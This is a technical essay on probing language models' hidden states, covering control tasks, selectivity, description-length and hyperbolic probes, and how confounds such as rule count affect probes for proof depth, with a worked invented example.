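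The result makes sense if we split the control task into two steps. The probe must identify the word from the hidden state and then recall its random label. GPT-2 can't have encoded the random labels, but it encodes which word it is processing, and training apparently makes the word's identity easier to decode. Hewitt and Liang's explanation of the ELMo layers relies on the same fact. Control accuracy therefore depends on both the probe and the hidden states, and a difference in selectivity between two models or layers needn't come from how well they represent the property of interest.

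### The argument from information theory

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) reject the distinction that control tasks are meant to draw between a probe learning the task and hidden states encoding the answer. They argue that probing should estimate the mutual information $I(T;R)$, which is how much the hidden state $R$ reduces uncertainty about the label $T$. Every probe gives a lower bound on this quantity, and a better probe gives a tighter bound. They therefore recommend using the most accurate probe available.

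Pimentel and colleagues also object to how control tasks work. Fixing one label per word removes the ambiguity that makes context useful in real tagging. The task then needs no trained probe, since a lookup table can store each word's label and return the most common label for new words. They add that memorising words is part of knowing a language, and ask why a probe should lose credit for it.

In Hewitt and Liang's example of the harm, their MLP probe often tagged "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, perhaps by combining separate signs that the word was plural and a name. The linear probe made this mistake less often. Pimentel and colleagues reply that the more accurate probe is less likely to mislead because it makes fewer mistakes overall.

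Processing a sentence can't add information about its grammar, and none is lost if different sentences always get different hidden states. Under their definition, a perfect probe would therefore find as much information in the hidden states as in the original text, an awkward consequence that they accept. Proof depth is a fixed function of the text, so its mutual information with the hidden states would be just as high before the model's first layer as after its last, and measuring it can't show whether the model has done any deduction.

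Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues reply that mutual information is the wrong quantity to measure. An encrypted document contains as much information about its topic as the decrypted version, but only the decrypted version is useful to a reader without the key. They propose measuring the information that a chosen family of probes, such as linear ones, can extract. Pimentel and colleagues also recommend studying how easily information can be extracted, but they don't define ease.

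Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend the original distinction within information theory. They split a probe's average loss into three terms:

$$\text{loss} = H(T) - I(T;R) + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$$

Here $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the label before we see the hidden state. The last term measures how far the probe's predictions $q$ are from the true probabilities $p$. A low loss can come from informative hidden states or from a probe that has learned to use them well, and we can't tell which from the loss alone.

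Zhu and Rudzicz's second claim is less convincing. They argue that control tasks are equivalent to control functions, which Pimentel and colleagues had proposed as an alternative, and that the errors of the two methods differ only by irrelevant terms. A control function keeps the real labels and degrades the hidden state, for example by replacing it with a context-free word vector. Zhu and Rudzicz's derivation assumes that the random labels are independent of the hidden states. In Hewitt and Liang's task they aren't, because the word determines the label and can be decoded from the hidden state. If they were independent, no probe could beat guessing, yet the MLP reached 92.8% accuracy.

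The experiments don't support the claim either. Across more than 10,000 probe configurations, the rank correlation between the two criteria was 0.16 for English, 0.09 for French and 0.14 for Spanish. Zhu and Rudzicz call this strong agreement because switching between accuracy and loss within a single criterion gave correlations just as low, from 0.06 to 0.18. That comparison mainly shows that all these rankings were unstable. Belinkov nevertheless reports that the two criteria are almost equivalent in theory and in practice.

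### Shuffled labels and untrained models

Some later work keeps the original design, such as *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025), which draws one random tag per word. But "control task" and "selectivity" now also refer to comparisons that test different things:

| Comparison | Hidden states | Labels | What a large gap argues against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control task | Trained model | Random, fixed for each word | Memorising a label for each word |
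| Shuffling across the dataset | Trained model | Real labels in random order | Chance or a faulty evaluation |
| Shuffling within groups | Trained model | Real labels, exchanged only within a group | Reading only the quantity that defines the groups |
| Random weights | Untrained model | Real labels | Text and architecture being enough without training |

Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, trained probes to predict whether two countries share a border. They also shuffled the labels across the whole dataset and called this a control task. Accuracy was 81% to 87% on the real labels and 49% to 52% on the shuffled ones. After shuffling, no rule connects the training labels to the test labels, so even a probe with an enormous capacity to memorise would score at chance on new examples. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026), which calls its version a random-label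 control, found the same on a three-way task, with accuracy of 33% to 34% for all 13 models. Subtracting such a score is nearly the same as subtracting a constant. Shuffling labels this way can expose a mistake such as testing a probe on its own training examples, but it can't measure memorisation.

Fixing one random label per item doesn't always give a control task structure that a probe can learn and apply to test data. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) assigns a random answer to each question in a visual benchmark and calls this a control task. A probe can learn these labels and apply them at test time only if the same questions appear in both training and test data. If each theory in RuleTaker, where many questions share a theory, had one random label, the same theories would have to appear in both.

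Shuffling labels within groups is more useful against confounds. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether transplanting a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will recover the right answer. States from earlier positions succeed more often, so a probe could score well by using position. One control shuffles the labels only among states at the same position. A probe that uses only position should score equally well on the shuffled and unshuffled labels. The paper's probes scored higher on the unshuffled labels in all 50 cases, with an average gain in AUROC of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other.

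*Refit the Probe* (2026) does something similar by swapping whole label sequences between texts, so that each position keeps its usual mix of labels. On bracket sequences, its control probes scored about 24%, which is what position alone would give, while the real probes scored 100%. For proof depth, a researcher could shuffle labels among queries with the same token count, then do the same for premise count or query position.

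A random-weights baseline keeps the labels but replaces the model's trained weights with random ones. Hewitt and Liang used an untrained recurrent network on top of ELMo's trained word vectors. A linear probe on this network tagged 96.3% of words correctly, almost as many as on ELMo's second layer. Its selectivity was 20.6, compared with 31.4 on the second layer, which suggests that the probe relied more on word identity when applied to the untrained network.

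For proof depth, an untrained model is in one respect a better comparison than a control task. Its hidden states can still contain information about token count and sentence form, so a probe that depends on these may score well on the untrained model too. But training can also make surface quantities such as text length easier to decode, so a probe could score higher on the trained model even if that model has not carried out any deduction.

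## Linear and nonlinear probes when the label can be computed from the input

A probe that performed the deduction itself would score well on both trained and untrained transformers, so its score would not show what the trained one had computed. Whether a probe can perform the deduction depends on which hidden states it receives and which functions it can learn from them.

### Recovering the text and chaining forward

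Let $S$ be the text of a theory and query, $D$ the depth and $R$ the hidden states. Both the depth and the states are fixed functions of the text, so $D = f(S)$ and $R = M(S)$, where $M$ is the frozen transformer. If no two texts give the same states, we can run $M$ backwards:

$$D = f(M^{-1}(R))$$

A perfect probe can therefore recover the text and then chain forward. As with grammar, the states can't contain more information about depth than the text does, so $I(D;R) \le I(D;S)$. The transformer's weights may contain general knowledge, but the text is its only source of information about this query. Training a probe doesn't add information either. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) notes that the labels and the loss only select one function of the hidden states.

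Pimentel and colleagues note that some function could in principle map even a single token's vector back to the whole sentence. A vector of 1,024 16-bit numbers has 16,384 bits, while a compact code for the Fiona theory, with its 14 facts, nine rules and tiny vocabulary, would need only a few hundred. But the token has to come late enough to attend to the query. In models such as GPT-2, LLaMA and Qwen, tokens can't attend to later ones, so a word in the theory has the same vector whatever query follows. A probe on that vector can't distinguish the query "Fiona is nice" from "Erin is nice", but a probe on the last token of the query can.

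Predicting depth is easier for a probe that takes every token's state as input than for one that has to recover the whole text from a single vector. If the probe takes the input embeddings, it has the same input as the transformers that Clark and colleagues trained to answer RuleTaker questions. A probe as large as those transformers could learn to predict depth without using anything computed by the layers of the model under study.

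Averaging the token states can remove information that a probe needs to compute the label. Suppose each starting vector is a word vector plus a position vector. Then "Fiona is cold. Erin is red." and "Erin is cold. Fiona is red." have the same average, so no probe of any size can recover who is cold. After a layer of attention, the vector for "cold" can include information about Fiona, which may survive averaging. A probe's score can therefore rise after the first layer because the network has linked words to their neighbours, even if it has not yet applied any rules.

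Real probes are far from perfect, though. Pimentel and colleagues trained 50 probes for each estimate and kept the best, but in six of eleven languages they still extracted less information about parts of speech from BERT, a 2018 transformer, than from fastText vectors, which ignore context. For Finnish, 0.25 bits of uncertainty remained with BERT and 0.19 with fastText. Perfect probes could not produce this result, because BERT's states determine the word and the word determines its fastText vector. A small probe trained on a few thousand queries is similarly unlikely to learn five rounds of forward chaining from scrambled text, but it might still learn a shortcut, such as a nonlinear combination of fact and rule counts. But the probes in *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) are much larger, with 46 to 86 million parameters, compared with 6,150 for the linear depth classifier described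 earlier.

### What a linear probe rules out

A linear probe can't do forward chaining. In the Fiona theory, adding the fact "Fiona is red" cuts the depth of "Fiona is nice" from 5 to 2 but leaves "Erin is nice" at 1. A linear probe on the sum of the starting vectors would shift both predictions by the same amount, because the new sentence adds the same vectors in both cases. If a linear probe on a later layer gets all four cases right, the transformer must already have combined the name in the query with the facts.

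A probe's accuracy can rise from one layer to the next without the model having learned anything that explains the rise. Voita and Titov compared ELMo with a copy whose layers above the word vectors had random weights. A small nonlinear probe labelled grammatical dependencies with 80.9% accuracy from the word vectors, 90.3% from the first random layer and 94.0% from the first trained layer. Random mixing of the words therefore produced nearly three quarters of the trained layer's improvement over the word vectors.

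A second advantage of linear probes is that a later layer could use any feature they find. Attention and the MLP both rescale the hidden state and then multiply it by a matrix, which can extract a linear feature directly. *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models* has a related reason for using only linear probes, which is to keep the probe's own computation out of the measurement.

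None of this rules out input length as a confound. In a model with position vectors, the last token's starting vector already depends on the text's length, and a linear probe can use this as readily as it could use depth. If length and depth have a linear correlation of 0.9, a regression on length alone explains 81% of the variance in depth. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) describes a linear probe that perfectly separated three kinds of reasoning using only the format of the tasks.

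### Depth on a curve

A linear probe can also miss depth that the model does encode. Suppose a model places depths 0 to 5 at equal intervals around a circle:

$$h_d = \left(\cos\frac{2\pi d}{6},\ \sin\frac{2\pi d}{6}\right)$$

The best scalar regression predicts 1.5 for both depth 0 and depth 2, and 3.5 for both depth 3 and depth 5. But a linear classifier makes no mistakes on the same states, because it can have a separate row of weights pointing at each of the six points.

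Something like this may have happened in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025), which tried to decode the number a model was about to write at each step of a calculation. The probe labelled "linear" did poorly, while an MLP and a logistic probe both reached about 92%, and a circular probe also did well. Because a logistic probe is normally a linear classifier, the result is evidence against the number being encoded along a single line, but not against linear decoding in general.

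Some encodings defeat both kinds of linear probe. If a query's only proof ends in a rule with two conditions, its depth is one more than the larger of their depths, $a$ and $b$. Suppose the hidden state encodes $a$ and $b$ along separate directions. Then

$$\text{depth} = 1 + \max(a,b) = 1 + b + \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b),$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. No linear probe can compute the larger of two numbers, but an MLP with two hidden units can. In this example the model has done all of the deduction except the last step, and the probe has done that one. A deeper MLP could start further back, from the depths of the conditions' own conditions. There is no sharp line between a probe that reads depth and a probe that deduces it, and a larger probe can take over more of the work.

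Researchers don't yet know how often language models store information nonlinearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) cites small recurrent networks that do, but reports no known case in a pretrained large language model where a variable that affects the output is stored that way. Its examples include a transformer trained on the board game Othello, where decoding the board seemed to need a nonlinear probe. Neel Nanda and colleagues later decoded the same board linearly by labelling each square as the current player's or the opponent's, instead of black or white. Linear decoding of proof depth could also depend on the label. A model might store the round of forward chaining linearly but not the distance to the conclusion.

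### Nonlinear maps and causal tests

Intervening on what a nonlinear probe finds might show whether the network uses it. Causal abstraction is a family of methods that use such interventions to test whether a network implements a given algorithm. The researcher runs the network on two inputs and uses an alignment map to translate each hidden state into new coordinates, some of which stand for a variable in the algorithm. The researcher then copies those coordinates from one run to the other, translates back and lets the network finish. If the network implements the algorithm, its output should change as the algorithm's output would if the variable had changed.

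*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can pass this test for any algorithm if the alignment map is unrestricted. In experiments on a task where the model must pick the right name to complete a sentence, the maps passed the test on 100% of swaps in language models with random weights. They also succeeded on the smallest trained models, which can't do the task. By the same reasoning, a flexible enough map could find an editable "depth" in a transformer that had never learned to deduce anything.

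The theorem does not apply to linear maps, but they can still produce false positives. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that they can imitate a hypothesised variable by linking features that have no causal relation to it. More flexible maps made this worse, and in one case the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether its verb was singular or plural. The paper still recommends trying richer maps when simple ones fail, which seems reasonable if the same map is also tested on an untrained model. Sutter and colleagues found one difference between trained and untrained models that remains in this comparison: as training progressed, simpler maps were enough for a perfect score.

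### Counting the bits

Voita and Titov's description length measures that sort of difference. In their account, Alice sends the labels to Bob, who already has the hidden states. If both have a probe that assigns probability $p$ to the true label, sending that label takes $-\log_2 p$ bits, which is small when the probe is confident and correct. The total also covers the probe, which Voita and Titov account for in two ways.

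In the online code, Alice never sends the probe's weights. She sends a small block of labels at the uniform rate, and then both train the same probe on it. She uses that probe to encode the next block, they retrain on everything so far, and so on:

$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{m-1} \log_2 p_i(\text{block } i+1)$$

Here $K$ is the number of possible labels, $t_1$ is the size of the first of $m$ blocks, and $p_i$ is the probability that the probe trained on the first $i$ blocks assigns to the next block's labels.

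Suppose we have 10,000 queries with six possible depths. One probe stays at chance for the first 100 labels, then gives the true depth a probability of 0.9. The first 100 labels take $\log_2 6$, or about 2.58, bits each to encode and the remaining 9,900 take 0.15 each, for a total of about 1,760 bits. Another probe stays at chance for 5,000 labels and then does equally well, for a total of about 13,700 bits. Both would have the same final accuracy, but the second had to learn something much harder, as we would expect if it were learning to deduce.

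The variational code charges for the weights directly:

$$L = \mathrm{KL}(\beta \,\|\, \alpha) - \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\beta} \sum_i \log_2 p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

The sender, Alice, and the receiver, Bob, agree in advance on a distribution $\alpha$ over the probe's weights, and training produces a distribution $\beta$. The first term of the code length, $\mathrm{KL}(\beta \,\|\, \alpha)$, is small when few weights have to be specified precisely. Voita and Titov's version also prunes units the probe doesn't need. Their probe started with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each. On ELMo's first layer, it kept 55 and 35 units for real part-of-speech tags, and 272 and 260 for random tags.

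The misleading accuracies on ELMo's plain word vectors, mentioned earlier, were part of a wider pattern. Accuracy ranked the real and random tags wrongly in eight of ten probe settings, while description length ranked them correctly in all ten. Voita and Titov say that their two codes agree, which is mostly true. One exception is the task of deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing. On the second layer, the variational code was shorter for the random model (54.3 kilobits, against 56.8 for the trained one), while the online code was shorter for the trained model (55 kilobits, against 65). It is therefore safer to compute both codes when models differ by only a few kilobits.

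Researchers still use minimum description length probing, for instance in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026). For proof depth, the method gives a longer code to a probe that has to learn deduction than to one that reads length from a single direction, which is easy to learn. A strong confound would therefore produce a short code for depth. The useful figure is the number of bits the hidden states save when the receiver already has the token count, rule count and other surface quantities.

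### Hyperbolic probes on PrOntoQA

Some researchers use curved probes because of the shape of proofs. The number of nodes in a tree can grow exponentially with depth, and so does the space around a point in hyperbolic geometry. In the Poincaré ball, a common model of that geometry, the distance between points $u$ and $v$ at curvature −1 is

$$d(u,v) = \operatorname{arcosh}\left(1 + \frac{2\|u-v\|^2}{(1-\|u\|^2)(1-\|v\|^2)}\right),$$

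so distances become very large near the edge. *Probing BERT in Hyperbolic Spaces* (2021) applied the idea to grammar trees, with a probe of only two matrices so that it wouldn't become a parser.

*Hyperbolic Geometry of Reasoning*, a 2026 workshop paper, tested it on 1,000 problems from PrOntoQA, a dataset of templated logic problems, with chains of one to five steps. The probes did not predict a depth for each problem. According to the author's own account, *What Hyperbolic Geometry Reveals About How LLMs Reason*, they mapped hidden states to points in five dimensions and tried to make the distance between two points match the distance in reasoning depth, apparently just the difference between two depths. The "DeepSeek-R1" of the abstract is a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on R1's outputs. The Spearman correlations were:

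| Model | Layer | Euclidean | Hyperbolic |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 23 | 0.842 | above 0.90 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 25 | 0.906 | above 0.90 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 27 | 0.488 | 0.967 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 27 | 0.955 | 0.967 |

From layer 8 to layer 21, the Euclidean probe scored about 0.97 on the DeepSeek model too. The author argues that the gap at layer 27 must come from the structure of the hidden states, because differences in depth fit equally well into either geometry.

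That doesn't follow, because the depths 1 to 5 lie on a line and PrOntoQA's chains don't branch, so there is no tree for hyperbolic space to represent. From layer 25 to layer 27, the average length of the hidden states falls by 41%, while the variance of their length roughly triples. A map into a bounded ball may simply work better for states of very different lengths, and a Euclidean probe on rescaled states would test this. The choice of tokens also mattered about as much as the geometry. In another experiment at layer 27, the hyperbolic probe scored 0.871 on words such as "wait" and "therefore", 0.468 on the last token and 0.390 on an average of all tokens.

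Every extra step in a chain needs another rule, and neither account mentions a control for length, so both probes may have been measuring how long the problems were. *HyperGuide* (2026) has a similar difficulty because its "depth" is the number of steps the model has written so far. Its hyperbolic encoder kept placing states further from the start as this number grew, while a Euclidean encoder levelled off.

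A probe can predict depth well but the distance between nodes poorly. On questions about nodes in explicitly described trees, *H-Probes* (2026) predicted a node's depth with a correlation of 0.911 but the distance between two nodes with only 0.371. *Hesitation Has a Geometry* (2026) has a better design for testing whether a geometry affects the model's behavior, though it studies hesitation rather than depth. It used hyperbolic and Euclidean probes to edit hidden states by about the same amount. On one mathematics benchmark, the hyperbolic edits raised accuracy by 0.6 to 1.8 points, while the Euclidean edits lowered it by 0.8.

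### Linear and MLP probes on Gemma

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, compared linear and MLP probes on Gemma-2-9B. They inserted an error into the model's written reasoning, let it continue, and used the probes to predict whether it ignored the error, corrected it explicitly or followed it to a wrong answer. Although the target isn't proof depth, the comparison shows what else can make linear and MLP probes perform differently.

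Each probe received hidden states from before, at and after the error, compressed to 128 numbers. For three classes, the linear probe has 387 parameters and the MLP about 34,000. The MLP reached 75.3% accuracy and the linear probe about 7 points less, barely above the roughly 67% that always guessing the most common class would score. Some of the 7-point gap may come from training, because the linear probe's training gave extra weight to rare classes, which tends to lower overall accuracy, and the settings listed for the MLP include no such weighting. When the probes only had to detect whether the model ignored the error, both scored about 80%.

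Several continuations came from the same question, so Jia and Mu used grouped cross-validation, which keeps all of a question's continuations together in either the training or the test data. This changed accuracy by less than 2 points, so the probes weren't relying much on recognising questions. Depth probes need the same precaution, because many RuleTaker questions share a theory and a large probe has more capacity to memorise theories.

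The labels mattered far more than the type of probe. Jia and Mu first labelled outcomes with keyword rules, and a probe scored 99.9%. When a language model assigned the labels, the same kind of probe on the same hidden states scored 75.0%. The keyword labels partly reflected which type of error had been inserted, and the probe had learned to detect the error type.

The gap between linear and nonlinear probes also varies with the target. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), the two kinds of probe were equally good at predicting how hard people find a problem. An MLP predicted whether a reasoning model would succeed with an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.64 for a linear probe. The MLP did worse than the linear probe at predicting that model's exact success rate.

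### What a gap says about depth

If an MLP predicts depth better than a linear probe, the model may represent depth along a curve. It may also have done most of the deduction, with the MLP computing the last step, or the MLP may have combined surface quantities in a way the linear probe couldn't. Barez and colleagues advise caution when only the MLP succeeds, but these explanations predict different results, so we can test them.

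If surface quantities explain an MLP probe's score, an MLP trained on those quantities alone should match it. A linear baseline isn't enough, because the probe could beat it just by computing a nonlinear function of them, such as the ratio of rules to facts. If the probe is doing the deduction itself, it should need many labels and should do nearly as well on the input embeddings of all tokens as on a later layer. If depth lies on a curve in activation space, a linear classifier should recover much of what scalar regression missed.

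When a linear probe and an MLP probe score the same, the MLP probably isn't doing much of the deduction itself, but both probes could be relying on input length. A gap that is wide in early layers and closes later would be more informative, because it would mean that the network had made linearly decodable what only the MLP could decode before. We could attribute that change to deduction rather than length only if it also appeared among queries about the same theory.

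## A small rule set in which premise count predicts depth

Researchers control for length and premise count in several ways, and a probe that looks good against one control can look useless against another. The dataset below shows why and is small enough to work out by hand. Both the dataset and its scores are invented.

Each theory has one fact, such as "Bob is big", and a chain of $d$ rules that leads from the fact to the query. With the rules "Big people are rough" and "Rough people are green", the query "Bob is green" has depth 2. The theory also has $k$ distractor rules, such as "Kind people are cold". Depth runs from 1 to 4, the number of distractors runs from 0 to 3, and all 16 combinations are equally common. The number of rules is therefore

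$$n = d + k,$$

and the premise count is always one more, because of the fact.

### What the rule count gives away

Depth and distractor count each have a variance of 1.25 and are independent, so $n$ has a variance of 2.5. Its covariance with depth is 1.25, which gives a correlation of

$$\frac{1.25}{\sqrt{1.25 \times 2.5}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \approx 0.71.$$

| Rules ($n$) | Possible depths | Average depth |
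|---:|---|---:|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1, 2 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 2, 3, 4 | 3 |
| 6 | 3, 4 | 3.5 |
| 7 | 4 | 4 |

The depths in each row are equally likely, so the best guess is right for one combination per row. Someone who knows only $n$ can therefore be right in 7 of 16 cases, or 43.75%, compared with 25% for a random guess. A single threshold on $n$ achieves this accuracy by assigning "1" to theories with up to four rules and "4" to longer ones.

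A regression probe that uses only the rule count also does well. The average depth is exactly $0.5 + 0.5n$, so the probe explains half the variance in depth, and its predictions have a Spearman correlation of 0.70 with depth.

### One score against three baselines

Suppose a probe on a transformer's hidden states predicts depth with 70% accuracy. We can train the same probe on three kinds of altered labels:

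| Labels | Baseline score | 70% minus baseline | Question it answers |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Shuffled across the whole dataset | 25% | 45 points | Does the probe beat guessing? |
| Shuffled among problems with equal $n$ | 43.75% | 26.25 points | Does it do better than $n$ allows? |
| One fixed random label for each $n$ | up to 100% | as low as −30 points | How well can it learn arbitrary labels for values of $n$? |

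The probe beats the full-shuffling baseline by 45 points, so it decodes some information that correlates with depth. But a probe that decoded only $n$ would also beat this baseline, by 18.75 points.

Shuffling depth labels only among problems with equal $n$, a method called restricted permutation, preserves the link between rule count and depth. *Using permutations to detect, quantify and correct for confounding* (2018) describes the method for medical data, where a classifier might recognise patients' age or gender instead of their disease. It swaps labels only within a group, such as young women. *Causality-based tests to detect the influence of confounders* (2019) points out that this exactly preserves the association between the confounder and the labels. The shuffle changes only the other connections between the labels and the data.

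Researchers repeat the shuffle many times, retraining on each shuffled set. *Using permutations to assess confounding in machine learning applications for digital health* (2018) uses the average of the resulting scores to measure how much of the confounder a learner picks up. In the invented dataset, that average is 43.75% if the probe can read $n$ from the hidden states, and falls towards 25% if $n$ is hard to read. A researcher can also compute the 43.75% directly from the rule counts, which doesn't depend on whether the probe can read $n$.

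Each group must also contain only theories with the same number of rules. Suppose we instead shuffle the labels within two groups, theories with up to four rules and theories with more. A regression probe that uses only the rule count $n$ explains 50% of the variance in the real depths but at most 33% of the variance in the shuffled labels. The difference would look like evidence of depth, although it comes entirely from the rule count. Token count raises this problem in practice, because few theories have exactly the same number of tokens and researchers have to group them into ranges.

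Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, calls the score that simple inputs already allow a floor. The score that the full input allows is a ceiling, and Garg reports what share of the distance between them a probe covers. For the 70% probe, this is

$$\frac{70 - 43.75}{100 - 43.75} \approx 47\%.$$

The same calculation with 25% as the floor gives 60%. The ceiling is 100% because the text determines depth.

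Garg applied this to published probes, including linear probes that had failed to decode disc colours from an Othello-playing transformer. A program given the player who placed each disc, but which ignored captures, labelled 80% of squares correctly, and this score served as the floor. The linear probe reached 74%, well above the 46% expected by chance but below the floor. When squares were labelled as the current player's or the opponent's, a linear probe reached 99% against a floor of 81%. Only this second probe exceeded its floor, so only it gives evidence that the transformer keeps track of captures.

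### A random label for each rule count

The last baseline adapts Hewitt and Liang's control task by assigning a fixed random label to each rule count instead of each word. For example, every theory with one rule might get the label "3", every theory with two rules the label "1", and so on up to seven rules. A probe that can decode the rule count $n$ and learn the label for each of the seven counts scores 100%.

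It is tempting to read selectivity, the real score minus this one, as a measure of depth beyond $n$. The best possible scores for three kinds of hidden state show why that is wrong:

| What the hidden states contain | Real depth | Shuffled among equal $n$ | Random label for each $n$ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Rule count only | 43.75% | 43.75% | 100% |
| Depth only | 100% | 43.75% | about 53% on average |
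| Both | 100% | 43.75% | 100% |

Selectivity is about 47 points when the hidden states encode depth but not rule count, and zero when they encode both, even though they encode depth equally well in the two cases. Shuffling among problems with equal $n$ gives a gap of 56.25 points in both cases, and no gap when the hidden states encode only rule count.

The control score also depends on how the model encodes $n$. If $n$ lies along a single direction, a linear classifier can assign each label to only one unbroken range of rule counts. Fewer than 6% of the possible random labellings have that form, so the probe will usually score below 100% even if it can read $n$ perfectly. The real labels are much easier to predict from $n$ because depth tends to rise with $n$, and a single threshold does as well as any other rule based on $n$.

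*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* uses two controls. One shuffles labels within positions, and the other gives each position in the written reasoning one random label. The random-label probes had an average AUROC of about 0.62 for one model and 0.60 for the other, against 0.84 and 0.80 for the real probes. The paper interprets this gap as what the probe decodes "beyond a state's position", but a linear probe could beat the random-label control using position alone. States at earlier positions recover the right answer more often, and a linear probe can learn that trend far more easily than arbitrary labels for hundreds of positions. Using position alone, it could not beat the shuffled-label control, which keeps each position's success rate.

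### Matching on rule count

We could also build a dataset in which the rule count doesn't predict depth, instead of correcting for it afterwards. *Probing Multilingual Sentence Representations With X-Probe* (2019) does this for the depth of grammar trees by taking equal numbers of trees of each depth from every range of sentence lengths. In the invented dataset, all four depths occur only among theories with four rules, so balancing it this way would discard 12 of the 16 combinations.

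Generating new theories avoids the loss. We choose $n$ from 4 to 7, choose $d$ independently from 1 to 4, and fill the remaining $n - d$ places with distractors. Rule count now has no correlation with depth, but the distractor count has a correlation of −0.71. The confound has moved from one quantity to the other and changed sign. No other choice of theories can remove both correlations, because

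$$\mathrm{Cov}(d, n) - \mathrm{Cov}(d, k) = \mathrm{Cov}(d, n - k) = \mathrm{Var}(d),$$

which is greater than zero whenever depth varies. With $n$ fixed at 4, a theory with no distractors has depth 4 and a theory with three distractors has depth 1, so counting the distractors gives the depth exactly.

Matching can remove one confound and leave others, as Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) show in *What you can cram into a single \$&!#\* vector*. They sampled sentences so that grammar-tree depth was no longer correlated with length. This made length almost useless as a predictor: a classifier given only the length scored 18.1%, against 17.9% for always giving the most common answer. But a classifier given the average of the sentence's word vectors still scored 37.1%, and one using an untrained recurrent network reached 46.2%. Training that network to translate raised the score only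 to about 52%, so most of its advantage over guessing came from the word vectors and the architecture.

Another approach is to give the probe the confound directly and measure what the hidden states add. *Wave to Syntax* (2023), a study of speech models, predicts tree depth from word count and a list of the words used, with and without hidden states. Hewitt and colleagues' conditional probing turns this kind of comparison into a single measure.

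Conditional probing can give a very different answer from subtracting the scores of two separate probes. Suppose the hidden states contain only the distractor count. In the original dataset, they predict depth at chance, 25%, which is 18.75 points worse than the rule count $n$ alone. But a linear probe that receives both the hidden states and $n$ can subtract the distractor count from $n$ and score 100%, a gain of 56.25 points over $n$ alone. Conditional probing correctly shows that the hidden states add information about depth, although they contain none on their own.

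### Confounds and parts of depth

Matching can't remove everything, so we need to decide what it should remove. A useful test is whether we can change a quantity without changing the proof. Adding a distractor increases the theory's length and rule count, reordering the sentences changes their positions, and replacing "rough" with "quiet" throughout changes the vocabulary, but none of these edits changes the proof. These quantities only correlate with depth, so a probe that depends on them is reading a confound.

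The number of rules the proof uses fails this test, because in an unbranched chain it is the depth. Removing it, for example by residualisation, would also remove depth. The distractor count is a mixed case because it only correlates with depth on its own, but determines depth when combined with the rule count. It therefore matters how a probe or a model could obtain the distractor count.

If every distractor were about animals and every useful rule about people, a model could count distractors by their vocabulary. A better dataset uses the same words for both, so that whether a rule is a distractor depends on the query and can't be inferred from the rule's wording alone. For example, "Green people are young" is a distractor when the query is "Bob is green", but it is part of the proof when the query is "Bob is young".

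Even then, a model might find all the relevant rules and count them without working out their order. Branching proofs can separate this count from depth. Three rules may form a chain of depth 3, or two of them may each prove one condition of the third, which gives a depth of 2. Both theories can have the same numbers of rules and distractors, so a difference in the probe's predictions can't come from either count. But the branching proof needs more conditions and usually a second fact, so the researcher has to add unused conditions and facts to the other theory to match.

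### Several queries about one theory

The most direct way to hold length and premise count constant is to ask several questions about the same theory. For example, a theory might contain the fact "Bob is big" and four rules that lead from big to rough, rough to green, green to young, and young to kind. "Bob is rough", "Bob is green", "Bob is young" and "Bob is kind" then have depths 1 to 4. A probe that uses only the theory's length or rule count must give all four the same depth, so it will be right 25% of the time and can't rank them.

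RuleTaker's design allows this comparison because each theory has provable queries at every depth up to the dataset's maximum. Clark and colleagues also put each theory in only one of the training, development and test sets, so a probe trained and tested on the same splits can't improve its test score by recognising a theory from training.

Zhong and colleagues built the within-theory comparison into the training of their depth probe. For two statements $u$ and $v$ from the same proof, with $u$ one step deeper, they minimise

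$$\log\left(1 + e^{-(w^\top h_u - w^\top h_v)}\right).$$

The loss is small when the probe gives the deeper statement a higher value. Anything the theory adds equally to both hidden states cancels in the subtraction, so learning it does not reduce the loss. The evaluation then averages Spearman correlations computed separately for each proof. A single correlation over all proofs could also be high because the probe distinguishes long theories from short ones.

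The comparison has a built-in check for models whose tokens can't attend to later ones. If a probe on the theory's tokens appears to rank the queries that follow, the experiment contains a mistake.

### What still varies within a theory

A depth-0 query repeats a sentence of the theory. Suppose a theory has one query at each depth from 0 to 5, and a probe detects only whether a query is a copy. If it predicts 0 for the copy and 1 for the rest, it is right on two of the six queries, or 33%. It also ranks 67% of pairs correctly if we count each tied pair as half correct. Its Spearman correlation within the theory is 0.65, although it can't distinguish depth 1 from depth 5.

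The usual controls don't detect this. Zhong and colleagues compare their probe with one that receives the statement without the theory, one that uses a bag of words, and one trained on shuffled labels. A probe without the theory can't detect that a statement repeats one of the theory's sentences. A bag of words doesn't record which words occurred together in a sentence, and shuffled labels test only for chance.

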